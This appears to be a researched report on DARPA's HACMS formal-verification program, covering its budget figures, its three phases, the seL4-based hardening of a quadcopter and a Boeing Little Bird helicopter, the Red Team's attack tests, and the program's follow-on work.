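The latest figures for each year through 2016 add up to about $106.7 million. This is not the program's total cost, because the 2016 figure is only a request and the sum leaves out 2017, when the work ended. The eventual figure can differ from the request by millions of dollars. DARPA requested $29 million for 2015, but a year later it put the amount at $24 million.

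Even $24 million is well above the $16.5 million on DARPA's list of 2015 obligations. Budget figures and obligations measure different things, and the government may commit research money after the year for which Congress provided it. DARPA may also have spent some of the difference on work that the list doesn't cover.

HACMS also took up a growing share of the budget line for information and communications technology, rising from 2.3% in fiscal 2012 to 9.7% of the request for 2016. The line itself barely changed in size. *Information & Communications Technology*, the February 2012 book, gives a total of $354.1 million for fiscal 2012, and the four projects listed in *Information and Communications Technology*, the February 2015 book, add up to a request of $356.4 million for 2016. DARPA's largest request for HACMS was for 2016, the program's last full year under its original schedule.

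The early figures are harder to compare because DARPA split a separate program, called VET, out of the HACMS line in the April 2013 book. VET was meant to help the Defense Department check the commercial devices it bought for hidden malicious functions in their software and firmware (the software built into a device's hardware). This was a different problem from the one HACMS had taken on, since a buyer has to examine whatever the manufacturer delivers.

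DARPA requested the $17 million for 2013 before the split, and that figure may include money for vetting. The drop to $16.064 million is therefore not good evidence that anyone cut the work on vehicles.

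## The three phases and the end of the program

At its February 2012 briefing, DARPA presented a plan for a four-and-a-half-year program with three 18-month phases. The program was to run from July 2012 to December 2016 (the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2012 to the first quarter of fiscal 2017).

The teams started and finished slightly later. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a web page by the research group behind seL4, puts the kickoff in August 2012 and the final demonstration, in Sterling, Virginia, in April 2017. The University of Minnesota's *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Mod* dates the air team's project from 1 August 2012 to 28 April 2017. Most accounts therefore give 2017 as the end of HACMS, and the money stopped then too. DARPA's May 2017 budget book has $12.974 million for the program in fiscal 2017 and nothing for 2018. (It also puts fiscal 2016 at $20.475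 million, far below the $34.5 million request. With these figures, the six years come to about $105.7 million.)

| Phase | Planned dates | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2012 to December 2013 | Kickoff, August 2012; results of the first attacks, February 2013; quadcopter demonstration, January 2014 |
| 2 | January 2014 to June 2015 | Helicopter flight with seL4, July 2015; demonstration of a quadcopter with seL4, August 2015 |
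| 3 | July 2015 to December 2016 | In-flight attack on the helicopter, February 2017; final demonstration, April 2017 |

Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed HACMS in turn. Their joint paper, the fullest published history of the program, does not date the handovers, but it places Fisher at Tufts and the other two at DARPA by September 2017. Launchbury had also co-written a 2014 paper on Ivory, the air team's programming language, which the joint paper praises. Because the managers were describing their own program, their account of the security tests needs checking against the Red Team's.

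### Pairs of vehicles, and the first attacks

The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, each made up of an experimental vehicle and a transition vehicle. Everyone on the program could examine all of the experimental vehicle. The transition vehicle was proprietary or otherwise restricted, so only people whose organizations had ties to it could work on it. Researchers developed their tools on the experimental vehicle, and the transition vehicle's own engineers then applied those tools to it. The air team's experimental vehicle was a hobby quadcopter, and its transition vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots but can also fly without one.

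This arrangement also tested whether engineers who were not proof specialists could use the results, and apparently they could. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that Boeing's engineers did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter's software.

Before that, the Red Team spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their documentation and source code. DARPA had planned on two research vehicles and two military ones, and Fisher and colleagues report serious vulnerabilities in "all of the platforms". The testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to stop accepting its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. The managers were not surprised. The manufacturer had probably been less concerned about someone taking over the aircraft than about its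 owner losing control of it.

According to Klein and colleagues, the Red Team also got far enough into the helicopter in 2013 that it could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. This gave DARPA the direct evidence about military vehicles it had lacked when it started the program. In its later case study, *HACMS: High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, DARPA adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

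### Phase 1: rebuilding the quadcopter

The air team started from the ArduCopter, a commercial quadcopter with no security. Its software was a single block that ran without a real-time operating system. In the first six months the team fitted a slightly more powerful processor and reorganized the software to run on an open-source operating system. It then began replacing parts of the software. NICTA wrote eChronos, a small operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. Galois rewrote the flight control and radio code in Ivory and added a module to detect an attacker flooding the radio link. A companion language, Tower, generated the code that connected the tasks, along with a model of the design for other tools to analyze.

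The resulting SMACCMCopter could stabilize itself and hold its altitude and direction, but it had only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between GPS waypoints.

Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved about the whole system: the software is memory safe, it drops any message that is malformed or comes from someone without the right credentials, and any valid message that reaches the aircraft will eventually affect the motors. The last property is weaker than the air team's requirement that the aircraft carry out commands promptly, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

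The Red Team received the SMACCMCopter after 16 months, a month earlier than planned, and so had six weeks to attack it instead of about four. It again had all the source code and design documents, but it could not break in.

This is good evidence, because the same attackers had taken over the original aircraft under much the same conditions. But it does not show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original had no security at all, and ordinary encryption and authentication might have been enough to stop the first attack. Nobody built a third quadcopter with conventional security for comparison.

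The program's best-known compliment came from a penetration tester at DARPA, who said the SMACCMCopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". That may have been true, given how little security hobby drones had, but it was one expert's impression. The Red Team did not test any rival drones for comparison, and the SMACCMCopter lacked some of its original functions and had faced only wireless attacks.

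### Phase 2: a hostile program on board

Few manufacturers can replace all of a vehicle's software. In the second phase, the air team therefore made the quadcopter more like the helicopter, with one computer to fly it and another to handle communications and the mission. The team deliberately installed unverified software, a camera application running on Linux, on the mission computer.

The seL4 kernel kept this software apart from the flight-critical software. A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a "capability", a token that identifies the object and the actions allowed on it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs cannot forge them. An attacker with administrator rights inside Linux can do anything Linux can do, but Linux holds no capability for the flight-critical software's memory. It can only send messages to a trusted component, which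 checks them. The proof about seL4 matters because a single bug in the kernel could let an attacker bypass this protection.

Klein and colleagues describe how engineers can introduce this separation into an existing aircraft, using a simplified version of the Little Bird as an example. The engineers first put all the old mission software into one virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4, which adds no security. Next they split the software among several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them. Then they rewrite the most critical parts, such as communications and encryption, to run directly on seL4, and leave the camera software in its Linux compartment. Launchbury called the process a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes.

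For the tests at the end of the phase, the Red Team again had six weeks and again failed to break in by radio. DARPA then gave it full administrator access to the Linux partition, as if a first attack had already succeeded. The testers could run any code there, but they could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight. In one test, they attacked the quadcopter from its camera partition while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying.

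This was a much harder test than the one in Phase 1. It is also better evidence for the value of proof in particular, because encryption does nothing against an attacker who is already on board.

The Little Bird flew with seL4 in July 2015, 18 months ahead of plan according to Fisher and colleagues. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

The helicopter's protection was still incomplete. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, because the hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they linked their proofs to the security analysis of the whole system only informally. They had proved only one kind of communication code correct, and their proof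 that the system starts up correctly covered a precise model of the startup program rather than its code.

### Phase 3: insiders and suppliers

In the last phase, the air team added geofencing, a monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. It was meant to limit the damage from an attack or bug that got past the other protections. The team also gave the helicopter verified software to determine whether it was on the ground, and replaced part of its flight control code with code generated from Ivory.

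The closing demonstration covered two attacks, one by a disloyal maintenance worker and one through a camera that arrives with malware already installed. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) describes the maintenance attack. The Little Bird has a USB port for saving flight data, and its camera can guide it, for instance by locking on to a spot on the ground for the aircraft to circle. The Red Team wrote a virus that entered through the port, infected the data-logging program and then sent the camera a command to stow itself. On the original software, the crew would have had to abort the mission. The rebuilt version gave the logger and the camera separate partitions, so the virus could not leave the logger.

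### Which aircraft the Red Team attacked in flight

The published accounts differ on whether the Little Bird helicopter was attacked in flight. Fisher and colleagues describe an in-flight attack on the quadcopter at the end of Phase 2. They report flight tests and security tests of the helicopter in that phase, but do not say whether the security tests took place in flight, or whether the helicopter was airborne for the Phase 3 demonstration. DARPA's case study says the Red Team attacked the helicopter in flight "with two test pilots on board", but gives no date.

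Klein and colleagues report that in February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew its route autonomously while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight. Both in-flight attacks therefore seem to have happened, the one on the quadcopter in 2015 and the one on the helicopter about a year and a half later.

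DARPA's version appears to merge several events. DARPA writes that the two test pilots were "at the controls" and remarked that the aircraft flew as it always had. In the managers' paper, the safety pilot on the earlier flight makes a similar remark, and Klein and colleagues say that in February 2017 the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA also writes that the team was willing to risk the pilots' lives. There was some risk, but an experienced pilot was on board so that someone could take over.

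### The ground vehicles

Much less is public about the ground side. Trustworthy Systems describes a Ground Transition Team that was led by HRL and included Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, MIT and TARDEC, the US Army's vehicle research center. The team's experimental vehicle was the GVR-Bot, a small TARDEC robot, and its transition vehicle was a self-driving version of the Army's Heavy Equipment Transporter, a very large truck. Both ran software based on seL4.

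These two ground vehicles probably joined the program late. Trustworthy Systems announced in November 2015 that its technology would go into ground vehicles, and Draper Laboratory says it assessed a newly selected platform at the start of Phase 3. Earlier ground work used other machines, including an American car that Carnegie Mellon used to test its monitors. No published account describes the Red Team's tests of the car in nearly as much detail as those of the aircraft.

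The ground team also had a different aim: to create a set of tools with which non-experts could build systems that mixed verified and unverified software. Draper Laboratory's final assessment suggests this was hard, because non-expert users could misunderstand what a tool had proved, overestimate their protection, and end up with an insecure system. Draper does not name the tools.

### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

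DARPA says of the Little Bird that "to this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked", and that hackers also failed in a "hack the drone" challenge at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Fisher is more careful in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, claiming only that the Red Team could not disrupt the operation of the rebuilt aircraft in any test after the first. She adds that the team knew the systems well because its members had attended the design meetings.

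Draper Laboratory agrees that the final vehicles had "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained and gives the example of an air platform violating its geofence. The managers had written that neither the disloyal worker nor the infected camera could make the Little Bird leave its intended zone. Both statements can be true, since Draper does not say which aircraft was involved or what kind of attack it used. Draper attributes the violation to a specification that did not capture what the designers wanted, so software could satisfy it and still let the aircraft leave the permitted area.

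Draper writes that the Red Team's assessments and regular work with the researchers also exposed many other vulnerabilities, which the teams removed before the final delivery. One allowed a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. Testers found it by hand, and Draper then showed that its proof tools could find it too. Draper also used those tools to independently verify an air team program that only made two lights blink.

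"Never hacked" is fair if it means that nobody is known to have taken over a rebuilt aircraft from outside or broken out of the Linux partition, but it is too strong as a general statement. The lack of known hacks since 2017 is little evidence that the Little Bird is secure, because few people have had access to its software. The evidence for the quadcopter is stronger because its code is public and the DEF CON challenge let strangers try to hack it, although DARPA does not say how many people took part or how long they had.

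### What followed

During Phase 3, researchers studied how HACMS technology could help other military systems: small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles self-driving, control screens for shipboard machinery, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system. McKenna reports that in April 2017 DARPA gave the Rockwell Collins team another contract to apply its tools, starting with Navy programs. DARPA has since said that it applied them successfully to satellites and convoy trucks. It has not published how many vehicles in regular service use the tools, so it is hard to judge how widely they have been adopted.

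HACMS also attracted some civilian interest. *Security Hardened Cyber Components for Nuclear Power Plants* (Franusich, 2016) describes a proof-of-concept toolkit that the company SpiralGen built from HACMS technology with money from the Department of Energy.

The managers had hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs of correctness. Contractors would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them for civilian products such as pacemakers. Fisher credits the program's success with prompting Section 1657(c)(3) of the defense authorization act named for Senator John McCain. The section directs the Defense Department to study formal methods and tools "such as the HACMS program", but it does not require their use.

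DARPA continued with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), for which it requested $17 million in fiscal 2018. According to its budget book, CASE builds on HACMS technology and includes tools to work out what protection a system needs before anyone designs it. This addresses the kind of weakness that Draper had found in the specifications. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) lists automatic design changes to counter threats and easier access to seL4's guarantees among CASE's aims. The same budget book includes funding for SSITH, a program on secure hardware, because HACMS had assumed that the hardware was correct. In December 2023, DARPA named HACMS its most impactful program with ten years' hindsight.

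In 2017, Fisher and colleagues still saw large obstacles to wider use of formal methods. A 2006 study had estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in the field. Proofs also took a great deal of work. RockSalt, a checker that confines untrusted code in a web browser, has 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof. The air team had avoided much of this work by reusing a kernel that others had already done the work of verifying and by leaving the camera software unverified.

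AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should reduce that labor. People will still have to decide what to prove. The aircraft broke its geofence because of a poor specification, and an AI-written proof of the same specification would not have stopped it.
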